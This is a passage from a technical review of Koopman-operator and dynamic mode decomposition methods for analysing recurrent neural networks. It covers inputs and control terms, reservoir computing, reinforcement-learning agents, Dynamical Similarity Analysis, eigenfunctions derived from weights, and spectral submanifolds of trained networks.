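The input pushes this component by ξᵀB x(t). This push is the same in every state, unlike the exact push ∇ψ·u.

### When a linear input term is enough

An exact linear model with an added input exists only for systems with a special structure. Mezić and colleagues give the example

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)² + u(t),  x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t).

The observables x₁, x₂ and x₂² suffice, because x₂² is multiplied by 0.81 at every step. But if the input also entered the second equation, the square would become

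(0.9x₂ + u)² = 0.81x₂² + 1.8x₂u + u².

The term 1.8x₂u multiplies the state by the input, and no choice of A and B can express this product with these observables. In general, when the observables include the state itself, a model can be exact only if, in some linear coordinates, the input acts additively and never reaches the variables that enter nonlinearly. Recurrent networks usually violate this condition because the recurrent weights spread the input to all units.

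Bilinear models add terms for products of observables and inputs. More generally, the matrix can depend on the input, so that g(h(t+1)) = A(u) g(h(t)). Mezić and colleagues report that the dynamics can take this form exactly when some finite set of observables is closed under the Koopman operator for every input. This is a strong requirement, and a flip-flop network already violates it at u = 0 if the observables are continuous and separate the memories.

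DMD with control on unit activities has two further limits as a model of trained networks. First, if all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1, each constant input has exactly one fixed point, (I − A)⁻¹Bx. Changing the input can move this point, but the model cannot represent two memories or the loss of one. Second, the contributions of successive inputs add up, so replacing an earlier word with "not" shifts the final state by the same amount whether the next word is "good" or "bad". The model therefore cannot reproduce the mechanism Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found, in which "not" changes the effect of the words that follow.

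### A trained LSTM with its input included

KANN omits the input, but Termehchi and colleagues included it when they studied an LSTM that forecasts electricity use. The network had two layers of 128 units and predicted the next 24 hours of a building's consumption from the previous 96. Each unit has a hidden state and a cell state, so the full state has 512 dimensions. The data covered one year at hourly intervals.

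They fitted A and B separately for each layer, using the first layer's hidden states as input to the second. In the combined matrix, the second layer depends on the first but not the reverse, so the connection between the layers does not affect the eigenvalues, which are those of the two layers' separate matrices.

Termehchi and colleagues then used the model to correct the trained network. They disturbed the input series and added a feedback signal to it, designed to keep the disturbances from spreading through the state. To calculate this signal, they reduced the 512 dimensions to the 50 that the input could influence most. In 10 trials per type of disturbance, the feedback cut the mean squared forecast error by an average of 75 percent for disturbances of fixed size and 59 percent for disturbances drawn from a uniform distribution.

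These results suggest that the linear model captures enough of the input's effect to design a correction. They are weaker evidence about the LSTM's dynamics, because Termehchi and colleagues don't report how accurately the model predicts the hidden states. They also fitted the linear model to states from the same test period as the disturbed series. A comparison with a simple filter on the input would show how much the model of the hidden states contributed.

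### Input dynamics in the hidden states

The KANN fit could mistake persistence in the text for memory in the network, and any input with slow dynamics of its own can cause the same error. Let one unit follow h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + x(t), while its input decays as x(t+1) = 0.9x(t). The unit's own eigenvalue is 0.5. The unit and its input together form an autonomous system with two linear eigenfunctions:

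- x, with μ = 0.9, which belongs to the input process.
- h − 2.5x, with μ = 0.5, which measures how far the unit is from following its input.

The second soon becomes negligible, so h ≈ 2.5x, and the hidden unit also decays by a factor of 0.9 per step. DMD on the recorded values of h then returns 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Including the input does not always solve the problem. Once h = 2.5x, every pair of coefficients with 2.5a + b = 2.25 fits h(t+1) = a h(t) + b x(t) perfectly. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest pair, a ≈ 0.78 and b ≈ 0.31, and 0.78 is neither the unit's eigenvalue nor the input's. DMD with control needs inputs that vary independently of the hidden state. Adding random pulses to x, or recording before h settles to 2.5x, would recover a = 0.5 and b = 1.

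The same thing happens in larger networks where the effect of the starting state dies out. The hidden state then depends only on the input history. If the inputs come from an autonomous system whose present state determines its past, that history is a function of the system's present state, so the hidden units are observables of the system.

Some researchers use this effect deliberately in reservoir computing, where the recurrent weights are fixed, often random, and training adjusts only the output weights. *Koopman Identification of Nonlinear Systems via Reservoir Liftings* (Gu, Yang and Shi, 2026) uses a reservoir's states as a dictionary for the system that drives it, and shows that the reservoir's finite memory determines which of that system's eigenfunctions can be recovered. The same effect causes errors when researchers want to study the network itself, which is why *BRAID* (2025),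 a method for modelling neural recordings, includes measured inputs.

### How training can make input dynamics the network's own

Kaplan, Padoan and Bizyaeva (2026), in *On Dominant Manifolds in Reservoir Computing Networks*, show how the dynamics of the input process can become part of a trained network. They mainly study linear reservoirs,

dh/dt = −h + Wh + W_in u,

where W and W_in are fixed. Training chooses output weights W_out so that W_out h reproduces the current input u. To forecast, the network then receives its own output in place of the input:

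dh/dt = (−I + W + W_in W_out) h.

Before training, the reservoir's activity dies away without input. The first theorem describes the network after training on an infinitely long, bounded signal. Let q be the number of independent directions in which the signal moves the hidden state. If the reservoir contracts in all other directions, the trained network has exactly q eigenvalues with zero real part, and the rest have negative real parts. This is because the driven states stay bounded and their average squares and products settle to constant values, so a linear system that reproduces them can neither amplify nor damp them on average.

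For the simplest reservoirs, where W = ωI with ω < 1, Kaplan and colleagues connect these eigenvalues to Koopman theory. All eigenvalues start at −1 + ω, and with d input channels at most d of them move. If the input is constant within each sampling interval of length Δt, the eigenvalues associated with the input are

λᵢ = [(1 − ω)α/(1 − α)] (1 − νᵢ), where α = exp(−(1 − ω)Δt).

The νᵢ come from a backward DMD, which predicts each input sample from the next one. The reservoir's fading memory smooths the samples first. Because the prediction runs backwards, each νᵢ approximates the reciprocal of a discrete-time Koopman eigenvalue of the system that generates the input. The approximation is exact, apart from starting effects, if the smoothed inputs are closed under that system's dynamics.

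For short sampling intervals, the bracket is about 1/Δt. If the input process has the continuous-time eigenvalue λ, then νᵢ = exp(−λΔt) and 1 − νᵢ ≈ λΔt, so the trained network's eigenvalue is approximately λ. For example, two input channels carrying sin 2t and cos 2t would give the network eigenvalues close to ±2i. With only one of these channels, a single eigenvalue would move, and it would stay real.

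Kaplan and colleagues tested this with data from the five-variable Goldbeter oscillator. The reservoir had 100 units, and all its eigenvalues started at −2.4. As they increased the training data to 630 samples, five eigenvalues moved close to the imaginary axis and the other 95 stayed where they were. Duplicating one input channel did not move a sixth eigenvalue toward the axis, because the copy carried no new information.

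This result also shows why recorded hidden states alone may not show whether the input or the network maintains an oscillation. The external signal maintains it during training, and the network's own feedback maintains it afterward. If the forecast is accurate, the hidden states are nearly the same in both cases, and so are the eigenvalues that DMD finds. But when we remove the external input, the untrained reservoir's activity dies out, while the trained network with feedback continues to oscillate.

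The theorems do not explain how training creates attractors. A linear system with purely imaginary eigenvalues oscillates at whatever amplitude it starts with, so it has no attracting cycle, and it cannot have several isolated memories. In nonlinear reservoirs, the Jacobian depends on the state. Kaplan and colleagues found that some of its eigenvalues moved well into the unstable half of the complex plane after training, and that there could be more of these eigenvalues than inputs. They say that finding the conditions under which training provably creates a few dominant directions in nonlinear reservoirs is current research.

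### Reinforcement-learning agents

An agent's actions affect its next observations, so its inputs depend partly on its own hidden state. Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, studied 100 agents that control simulated bodies. Each agent had a fixed reservoir, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained a controller on the reservoir's activity. There were 20 reservoirs for each of five types of connectivity. Total rewards ranged from 221 to 3,010 on a hopping task and from 17.8 to 128.7 on a swimming task.

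Mai and Clarke fitted DMD with control to the hidden states, using the current observation, previous action and previous reward as input. They compared the ten best agents with the ten worst, using a similarity measure from *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) designed to separate recurrent from input-driven dynamics. The best agents had similar fitted dynamics, while the worst differed more from one another. Mai and Clarke conclude that success at the task forces the dynamics to converge.

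There are at least two other explanations. Training did not change the recurrent weights, so the best agents may have had suitable reservoirs from the start. Alternatively, successful agents move in similar ways and receive similar inputs, which take their reservoirs through similar states. Since A is an average over the visited states, it can look similar even if the reservoirs have different attractors. Feeding the same recorded inputs to all 20 reservoirs and refitting A would help separate these explanations.

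The fitted A and B are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the inputs are not independent of the state, because they include the previous action, which depends on an earlier hidden state. Second, Mai and Clarke define the hidden state at time t as the state after the reservoir has processed the input at time t, but their equation uses that same input to predict the next state. If the code follows these definitions, the input is one step too early. Each reservoir also had only one training run, so the effect of its connectivity cannot be separated from chance.

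Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, applied DMD with control to agents' behaviour instead of their hidden states. The fitted states were environment variables, such as a cart's position and speed and the angle of the pole it balances, along with several of their earlier values. The inputs were the agent's actions. Redman trained 25 agents with each of two algorithms, PPO and A2C, on three tasks, and recorded 100 trials at each of several points in training.

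On the pole-balancing task, the average reward of the A2C agents hardly changed during the first 1,000 epochs. In the later part of this period, the largest eigenvalue magnitude fell towards 1 and the actions became able to steer the fitted state in more independent directions. The reward began to rise after 1,000 epochs and was much higher by 1,600. Redman suggests that the fitted quantities can reveal progress before the reward does. The evidence is one change in averages over 25 agents. A stronger test would check whether each agent's eigenvalues predict its own later improvement.

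The link between eigenvalues and performance also depended on the task. Better agents had eigenvalues closer to 1 in pole balancing, but smaller ones when they had to swing a two-link arm above a certain height, which requires a brief burst of movement.

The environment's rules stayed the same throughout training, so changes in A came from the agents visiting different states and choosing different actions. Redman's eigenvalues describe the system that generates an agent's observations while that agent is acting. Finding the attractors of an agent's own network would require recording its hidden states while holding the observations constant.

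## Does a Koopman spectrum identify the computation?

Two networks with the same Koopman eigenvalues can still store different quantities, respond differently to the same input, or use their memories for different purposes. Comparing eigenvalues seems a natural way to check whether networks work alike because eigenvalues don't depend on smooth changes of coordinates. Hidden states rarely match, even between networks that solve the same task, because training arranges, stretches and bends their activity differently.

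### Conjugate networks

Let F and G be the update maps of two networks with constant input. The networks are conjugate if there is a continuous, invertible map Φ, with a continuous inverse, such that

G(Φ(h)) = Φ(F(h)).

We can then translate a state and run the second network, or run the first network and translate the result, and get the same state. Φ maps attractors to attractors and basins to basins. If ψ is an eigenfunction of the second network with eigenvalue μ, then

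ψ(Φ(F(h))) = ψ(G(Φ(h))) = μ ψ(Φ(h)),

so ψ(Φ(h)) is an eigenfunction of the first network with the same eigenvalue.

A fit may still return different eigenvalues for the two networks. The map y = x³ turns dx/dt = −x into dy/dt = −3y, so these systems are conjugate, but their Jacobians have eigenvalues −1 and −3. The second system also has an eigenfunction with λ = −1, the cube root of y, but that function's slope is infinite at the attractor, so a fit with smooth observables will probably miss it. Eigenvalues at attractors are guaranteed to agree only if Φ and its inverse are both differentiable. Eigenvalues also depend on speed, so a network that follows the same paths twice as fast has eigenvalues λ twice as large, although its attractors and basins are identical.

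The converse fails more seriously, because networks that compute different things can have the same eigenvalues. The network dx/dt = x − x³ has two memories, at x = 1 and x = −1. On the basin x > 0, the function y = x⁻² − 1 maps it one-to-one into the system dy/dt = −2y, which has only one memory. If all our recordings come from that basin, the two networks are conjugate over the recorded states, and every eigenvalue matches. For chaotic systems, even the complete spectrum may not be enough to identify the system. Bernoulli shifts, which are idealised models of repeated random draws, all have the same Koopman spectrum, but shifts that produce randomness at different rates are not equivalent.

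### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, turned the idea of conjugacy into a distance between networks, called Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). It has four steps:

1. Stack each recorded state with a fixed number of earlier states.
2. Keep the r strongest patterns in the stacked data and rescale them to equal variance.
3. Fit an r × r matrix A that advances these patterns by one step.
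4. Repeat for the second network and compute d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖, where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices C (rotations and reflections).

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Ostrow and colleagues often instead report an angle, ranging from 0 to π, between the aligned matrices.

Restricting C to orthogonal matrices makes d a proper distance, but d can then be positive for conjugate systems. For example, the matrix [[0.9, 0.2], [0, 0.5]] and the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5 describe conjugate linear networks, yet no orthogonal C brings them closer than 0.145. The rescaling in step 2 largely solves this problem because it turns a linear change of coordinates into an orthogonal one when the two recordings contain corresponding trajectories.

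The main experiments compared DSA with ordinary Procrustes analysis, which rotates the recorded states themselves to make them overlap:

| Networks | Delays | Rank r | Result with DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 networks trained on the three-bit flip-flop | 75 | 100 | distances close to 0 |
| 300 noisy decision networks of three types | 100 | 50 | a linear classifier identified the type almost perfectly |
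| A ring attractor with increasingly distorted activity | 10 | 1,000 | distances of 0.05 to 0.12 |
| A line attractor gradually closed into a ring | 10 | 100 | close to 0, then a jump almost to π/2 |

The flip-flop networks had 50 units each and covered four architectures and two activation functions. Procrustes analysis grouped them by architecture, while a classifier given the DSA distances could identify the architecture only slightly better than chance. The DSA result agrees with earlier fixed-point studies, which found eight memories arranged like the corners of a cube in all such networks. However, Ostrow and colleagues gave every network the same 64 input sequences, and DSA has no term for the input, so the shared inputs may account for part of the similarity.

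*Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (Ghalambor, 2024) compared five architectures on six tasks involving perception, memory, timing and context. For most pairs of tasks, DSA could separate the networks even before training, so the inputs alone produced different fitted dynamics. Training made some pairs easier to separate and others harder. For tasks that shared components, the result depended largely on the initial weights. A DSA difference between trained networks is therefore evidence of different learned solutions only if it exceeds the difference between the same networks before training.

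That baseline is stricter than the one in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), which scores DSA against ten copies of the data with the time steps shuffled. Shuffling destroys all the dynamics, including those the input causes.

DSA was still more informative than two geometric measures, Procrustes analysis and centered kernel alignment, when *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compared them on networks that combine simpler dynamics. The study suggests that DSA's robustness to noise may be the reason, but did not test this.

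### Can DSA miss a difference between basins?

If the recordings contain no transients, the fitted matrix is the identity, as in the earlier example of two attractors recorded at rest. The distance between two such systems is therefore zero, even if their boundaries are in different places.

The 300 decision networks do not settle this objection. Of these, 100 had two attractors, 100 had a line attractor and 100 had a single stable point, and Ostrow and colleagues chose the inputs so that all three types had the same average trajectories. But every trial started at the centre, where small random displacements grow in the first type, persist along the line in the second and shrink in the third. A linear fit around the centre could therefore tell the types apart without any information about the basins. The inputs also differed between the types, which could have helped the classifier. A harder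 test would compare networks that behave alike near the starting point but have different numbers of memories.

Adding more delays does not remove the problem. The stacked states are continuous functions of the current state, so Liu and colleagues' theorem still applies, and DSA can separate a typical network's memories only if its fit is imperfect. How well it fits depends on the delays and the rank. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) also notes that the delay needs tuning before DSA captures nonlinear dynamics.

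A match between fitted matrices also does not determine which attractor in one network corresponds to which in the other. Suppose two networks have the same diagonal Jacobian at the origin, but one has memories at ±(1, 1) and the other at ±(1, −1). The identity map aligns the Jacobians exactly but does not map either memory in the first network to a memory in the second. Reflecting the second coordinate aligns the memories too, but both maps align the Jacobians equally well, so comparing Jacobians cannot show which map is correct.

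In *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in networks of 16 to 128 units. They copied a network by applying a known linear change of coordinates, then trained an alignment between the original and the copy. Some runs matched the Jacobians almost perfectly but misplaced the other fixed points. They also proved that the same problem arises for any inexact linearisation, including those based on nonlinear observables.

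Their alternative, DFORM, learns an invertible map between the two state spaces and measures how well the directions of motion agree. It ignores speed and doesn't need a Koopman fit, but it needs both networks' equations, and its basic form requires the networks to have the same number of dimensions. In a test on five two-dimensional systems, similarity scores were near-perfect between the two systems with one attractor and between the two with several, but much lower across these groups. A line attractor was fairly similar to both groups, as expected, because a small change to its equations can turn it into either kind of system.

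Even an exact conjugacy leaves out where the boundary lies relative to the inputs. Take dx/dt = x − x³ between its attractors and change the coordinate to

y = x + 0.4(1 − x²).

This map and its inverse are smooth, and the attractors stay at −1 and 1, but the boundary moves from 0 to 0.4. If both systems start at −1 and a brief pulse shifts each state by 1.2, both land at 0.2. The first system then switches to the other memory, and the second returns to −1. Their eigenvalues are identical, so only a comparison that includes the input can explain the difference.

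### Later versions of DSA

Huang and colleagues' InputDSA adds the input by fitting A and B, as in DMD with control, and comparing the matrices

(B, AB, A²B, …).

The columns of these matrices are the states the fitted network passes through after a brief pulse on each input channel. The method finds a single orthogonal matrix that aligns the two sets of responses, then uses it to compare the two A's and the two B's separately. When researchers record only some of the units, the unrecorded units pass on earlier inputs and distort the estimate of B. Huang and colleagues therefore use past inputs and recordings to infer the missing part of the state.

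The test used simulated 20-dimensional networks with only two recorded dimensions. Each network combined one of two recurrent matrices with one of two input matrices. The silhouette score measures how well distances separate known groups, with 1 as the best value. For the recurrent dynamics, DMD scored 0.60, ordinary DMD with control scored 0.68, and the new method scored 0.94. For the input, ordinary DMD with control scored 0.19 and the new method scored 0.83.

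In a second experiment, they trained 15 agents to find the source of an odour plume. The five best agents succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of trials, and the five worst never did. The recurrent dynamics did not differ significantly between the groups, but the best agents were much more alike than the worst in how their inputs drove them. Comparing eigenvalues alone could have missed this difference.

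InputDSA assumes that inputs add to the state, and it can't reliably separate the input's effect from the state's when the two are correlated. It could also miss the moved boundary in the example above. If the state is the only observable, B is the same for both systems, because the pulse shifts both states by the same amount.

Choosing the rank is another difficulty. In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) explain that too high a rank adds spurious modes, while too low a rank loses part of the dynamics. Their version, fastDSA, speeds up the search for C and keeps only the patterns that are stronger than noise would produce. On Lorenz trajectories projected into 128 dimensions with moderate noise, this rule correctly identified the three underlying dimensions. But as in ordinary DMD, a threshold on variance can discard a slow memory pattern.

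FastDSA estimates a rank for each of the two networks and uses the larger rank for both. A network's matrix may therefore change depending on which network it is compared to. This can break the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two networks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The workshop paper *Koopman Operator Based Dynamical Similarity Analysis for Data-driven Quantification of Distance* criticises the original DSA for violating this inequality and for being hard to interpret. The exact minimum over orthogonal matrices satisfies the inequality if each network's matrix stays the same across comparisons, but the numerical search may stop before it reaches that minimum, which could still cause violations.

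*A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (2025) proposes comparing each eigenvalue together with its eigenspace. This keeps information about the eigenfunctions that a list of eigenvalues omits.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

A description of the dynamics lets us predict how the hidden state will change. To explain a computation, we also need to know what the state represents, how the inputs set it, how the output depends on it, and which weights are responsible.

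A two-bit flip-flop network and a network that remembers which of four odours came last can both have four memories, and therefore four independent eigenfunctions with λ = 0. We can't tell from the eigenvalues whether the memories represent bits or odours. Even within the flip-flop, the first bit, the second bit and their product all have λ = 0. Decoding can identify the stored quantity. We record the value of each eigenfunction on trials with known inputs, fit a simple model that predicts the task variable from it, and test the model on new trials. The trials should vary other task variables independently, or the eigenfunction may appear to encode something only correlated with what it stores.

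A network can also store information that its output never uses. If the output is w·h and the hidden state is a sum of modes vⱼ weighted by eigenfunctions φⱼ, then

w·h = Σⱼ φⱼ(h) (w·vⱼ).

The number w·vⱼ is the direct effect of φⱼ on the output. In the linear network with matrix [[0.9, 0.2], [0, 0.5]], the modes are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). If the output is the activity of the second unit, the coefficients are 0 and 1, so the slow eigenfunction (μ = 0.9) has no effect on the output, however well we can decode it. For real tasks, the variation of each term across trials matters more than its average size. KANN's readout test lacked this comparison.

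Intervention tests whether the network's behaviour depends on the eigenfunction. In a linear network, adding c vⱼ to the state changes φⱼ by c and leaves the other eigenfunctions unchanged. In the same example, moving along (1, 0) changes only the slow eigenfunction. Moving along its gradient, (1, 0.5), would also change the fast one, so either could be responsible for a change in behaviour. A useful experiment sets φⱼ to the value it had on another trial and checks whether the output changes to match that trial. This keeps φⱼ within its normal range, although its combination with the other eigenfunctions may be unusual. For a basin boundary, Dabholkar and Barak's minimal pushes are interventions of this kind.

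### From eigenfunctions to weights

The eigenfunction equation also shows which weights sustain a pattern. For a continuous-time network

dh/dt = −h + W r(h),

where r(h) contains the units' outputs, the equation becomes

λψ = −Σᵢ (∂ψ/∂hᵢ) hᵢ + Σᵢⱼ (∂ψ/∂hᵢ) Wᵢⱼ rⱼ(h).

Each term in the second sum is the direct contribution of one weight to the growth of ψ at that state. For example, a network of two units with r = tanh and all four weights equal to 1 has memories at about (1.9, 1.9) and (−1.9, −1.9), and a saddle at the origin. Near the saddle, the growing eigenfunction is approximately h₁ + h₂. The leak term contributes −1 to its growth rate and the weights contribute 2, so λ = 1. We could confirm this by reducing all four weights together. Below 0.5, they contribute less than 1, which is too little to offset the leak, and the two memories disappear.

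Some eigenfunctions follow from the weights without any fitting. Claveau, Thibeault and colleagues, in *Analytical Koopman approach to recurrent neural networks*, derive them from rank-deficient weight matrices, in which some combination of the rows is zero. Let u be a vector with uᵀW = 0. For the network above, multiplying by uᵀ gives

d(u·h)/dt = −u·h,

so u·h is an exact eigenfunction with λ = −1, whatever the nonlinearity. With a constant input b added to the right-hand side, the eigenfunction becomes u·(h − b). If W has rank R in a network of N units, there are N − R independent eigenfunctions of this type, and the activity converges to an R-dimensional flat subspace. Claveau and colleagues illustrate this with three neuronal populations and a rank-2 matrix, where the activity converges to a plane.

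The result requires that the units combined in u decay at the same rate and that the weights multiply the units' outputs after the nonlinearity, so the derivation fails for dh/dt = −h + tanh(Wh) and for the usual step-by-step update tanh(Wh + b). W must also be exactly rank-deficient, which ordinary training does not guarantee. If uᵀW instead has a small length s, then |u·h| settles to at most s√N for N tanh units, which is 0.1 for 100 units and s = 0.01.

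These eigenfunctions describe information that the network loses over time, so they can't identify its memories. In the two-unit example, h₁ − h₂ decays with λ = −1. If we reduce every weight from 1 to 0.4, the network loses both memories and settles at the origin, but this eigenfunction and its eigenvalue stay the same.

The memories are in the remaining R dimensions. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) shows how to isolate them. If W = MNᵀ, where M and N have R columns, and the state starts in the space spanned by the columns of M, we can write h = Mz and study the smaller system

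dz/dt = −z + Nᵀ r(Mz).

This system is still nonlinear, and finding its basin boundaries usually requires a numerical method. In *Exploring recurrent neural network dynamics*, Claveau and colleagues obtain exact eigenfunctions for linear networks, single nonlinear neurons and feedforward networks. They explain that nonlinear recurrent networks can't be solved exactly in the same way, and plan to approximate their eigenfunctions by starting from feedforward networks.

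*Kuramoto meets Koopman* (2025) also derives exact eigenfunctions from the connections in networks of coupled oscillators. One family requires two groups of oscillators with no coupling to the rest of the network and none within either group. As with rank deficiency, this exact result depends on a special pattern of connections.

### When is the spectrum identifiable?

A spectrum is identifiable if enough data determine it, regardless of the random sample. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) prove this for models of the form

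g(F(h, x)) = A g(h) + B x,

where g is the vector of observables. The theorem requires the observables to be linearly independent and closed under the dynamics for every input, and the inputs to vary enough to separate A from B. The error in the eigenvalues then shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples.

The theorem was tested on three transformers, with layers treated as time steps and information from other words as the input. The estimates converged in all three. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the error shrank with an exponent of −0.506, close to the predicted −0.5.

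The same experiments show why an identifiable spectrum need not explain a computation. Dhor and Chen compared Koopman modes with principal components on a task where the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. The modes predicted the effects of disabling parts of the model better than random directions did, but worse than principal components did. Their test for whether two models share a spectrum also classified two models with the same architecture but different random seeds as different, which suggests that the spectrum is better at identifying a particular model than at identifying what it computes.

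A recurrent network is a more natural setting for the theorem because it applies the same map at every step. But a typical flip-flop network can't satisfy the closure condition with finitely many continuous observables that distinguish its memories. Without closure, Dhor and Chen define A and B by the best least-squares fit, which depends on the observables and the sampled states. More data would make the estimated eigenvalues more precise but would not remove the error from the choice of observables.

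## What do other methods reveal about the same attractors?

Researchers have used at least three other methods that rely on more than the Jacobian at a single fixed point. One switches between Jacobians at many points, another fits a low-dimensional surface that contains the slow motion, and a third traces basin boundaries piece by piece in networks with piecewise-linear units. Their results should match Koopman eigenfunctions in several places. Some apparent conflicts are only about what counts as a line or ring attractor.

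### Switching between Jacobians

Fixed-point analysis doesn't determine which fixed point to linearise around for a given state, and the errors accumulate when the linear approximation runs for many steps. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, addressed both problems by training a second model together with the recurrent network. An auxiliary network E takes the model's current state a and returns an expansion point e = E(a). The model then takes a linear step around that point:

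a(t+1) − e = J(e) (a(t) − e) + B(e) x(t+1).

J and B contain the derivatives of the recurrent network's update with respect to the state and the input. Training reduces the task errors of both models and the distance between their states. It also reduces |e − F(e)|², which pulls the expansion points e towards fixed points. The resulting model can run through a whole trial on its own.

But co-training can change the network we want to explain. On the three-bit flip-flop, an ordinary gated network of 100 units had the usual eight stable points with saddles between them. The co-trained network had eight marginally stable points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When Smith and colleagues changed the tolerance of their fixed-point search, they found more marginally stable points between the memories, where the ordinary network had saddles. Starting the co-training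 from the ordinary network's weights gave the same result. The task didn't require true attractors, because the trials lasted only 25 steps and an eigenvalue of 0.975 has a time constant of about 39 steps.

On a second task, co-training made little difference. A 128-unit network received two noisy inputs and had to output the running sum of the one selected by a context cue. With or without co-training, the network had one line attractor for each context and a leading eigenvalue of 1. The left eigenvector for this eigenvalue is the gradient of the slowest Koopman eigenfunction. It was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant input, so that input hardly changed the stored sum.

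### Slow surfaces attached to fixed points

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the collection of linear models with one nonlinear model on a curved surface called a spectral submanifold. The surface passes through a fixed point, where it is tangent to chosen eigenvectors of the Jacobian, and a state that starts on the surface stays on it. Many surfaces can meet these conditions, and the spectral submanifold is the smoothest.

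The small system from the discussion of fitting shows why smoothness matters. There h₁ becomes 0.9h₁ and h₂ becomes 0.5h₂ + 0.31h₁². For any constant c, the curve

h₂ = h₁² + c|h₁|^6.58

is tangent to the slow direction at the origin, and the system maps it to itself, because 0.9^6.58 = 0.5. Unless c is zero, the curve has only six continuous derivatives at the origin. The slow spectral submanifold is therefore h₂ = h₁². It is also the set where the fast eigenfunction, h₂ − h₁², is zero.

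For a stable fixed point, the theory requires that all eigenvalues have negative real parts and that no eigenvalue outside the chosen set is a low-order sum of eigenvalues inside it. The second requirement is nearly the same as the nonresonance condition for principal eigenfunctions. Unstable fixed points need a stronger version of it. In practice, researchers choose the dimension of the surface by looking for a large gap between slow and fast rates.

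Marraffa and colleagues used a program called SSMLearn, which fits two polynomials to simulated trajectories:

1. **The surface.** Describe each state by a few coordinates η along the chosen eigenvectors, and fit the remaining displacement from the fixed point as a polynomial in η.
2. **The motion.** Fit dη/dt as another polynomial in η.

The method needs at least one fixed point whose location is approximately known. Because the second polynomial is nonlinear, the model can contain several attractors. Liu and colleagues' theorem rules out multiple attractors in a typical continuous linear model that keeps them distinct.

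Marraffa and colleagues studied one network for each of three tasks:

| Network | Units | Dimensions of surface | Distance of trajectories from surface | Error of predicted trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, sensory input on | 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Decision, sensory input off | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sine wave | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Memory for an angle | 256 | 2 | about 0.01 | about 0.1 |

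### The decision network

The decision network receives two sensory inputs, s₁ and s₂, and a context cue. Its output must match the sign of the input the cue selects. Mante and colleagues introduced the task in 2013 and explained such a network by a line attractor made of slow points.

Marraffa and colleagues found a different structure when they set both sensory inputs to zero. States near the origin, where trials begin, all converged to one stable fixed point. One eigenvalue there was much slower than the rest, so trajectories first approached a curve and then moved slowly along it. They concluded that the slow points of the supposed line attractor lie on this curve, the slowest spectral submanifold of the fixed point. The attractors for the two choices also existed at zero input, but trajectories did not reach their basins before the stimulus.

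With the sensory inputs on, they found a saddle with one unstable direction. Its unstable manifold, the curve along which states leave the saddle, led to the two choices. A fifth-order polynomial in one variable was enough to predict the motion along this curve. The relevant input moved the saddle along the curve, so states near the origin fell into the basin of the correct choice. For s₂ = 0.036, the input's direct push along the curve pointed towards the wrong choice, but the network decided correctly because its state was on the correct side of the saddle. Changing the irrelevant input had almost no effect on the motion.

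A one-variable system reproduces the main steps:

dx/dt = −x(x² − 0.04)(x² − 1) + u.

When u = 0, the system has attractors at −1, 0 and 1 and unstable points at −0.2 and 0.2. Between the unstable points, the speed never exceeds about 0.003, so Sussillo and Barak's function q stays below 5 × 10⁻⁶. A search that accepts points with q this low would return the whole interval. But the interval contains only one attractor, with a decay rate of 0.04 and a time constant of 25. When u rises above about 0.003, the attractor at 0 merges with the unstable point at 0.2 and both disappear. At u = 0.01, the remaining boundary is at −0.28, and a state that was at 0 moves to the attractor near 1.

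The real network goes through four such mergers or splittings as s₂ increases from −0.015 to 0.020. The weakest inputs used in training, ±0.009, lie within this range, so the description of one saddle and two choices may not apply to them. Marraffa and colleagues could not fit one polynomial model for all values of s₂, because the fixed points that anchor the surface disappear. They used a separate theorem on strongly attracting surfaces to argue that a slow curve still exists throughout the range.

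### Is it still a line attractor?

The decision network has no line attractor if the term requires an exact curve of fixed points. Almost any small change in the weights would leave only isolated fixed points on such a curve. If nearly fixed states are enough, the network can have a line attractor that is also the slow submanifold of a stable point. In the one-variable system, a state between the unstable points moves by at most 0.03 in 10 time units. This drift may be negligible in a short trial, but it won't be in a long one.

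The two contextual networks also had different tasks. Smith and colleagues required a running sum at every step, so their network had to store a graded quantity. Marraffa and colleagues' network had to produce one of two final values and had nothing to store before the stimulus. It is therefore unsurprising that the first network has an eigenvalue of 1 and the second settles to a single point, and we can't infer what either network does from the other's result.

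The remaining factual question is how long a displacement along the curve lasts. The displacement test proposed for the sentiment network would measure this here too. A Koopman eigenvalue predicts the drift rate near a fixed point, and the polynomial model predicts it along the fitted curve.

### A cycle and a broken ring

The sine-wave network produces an oscillation whose frequency depends on a constant input. Sussillo and Barak had found fixed points in the middle of such oscillations, and Marraffa and colleagues found the cycle around one such point. The cycle lay on the fixed point's two-dimensional unstable manifold and attracted the surrounding trajectories. When the requested frequency was 1.9 Hz, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. A Koopman fit should return eigenvalues near ±12i per second, since 2π × 1.91 = 12.0.

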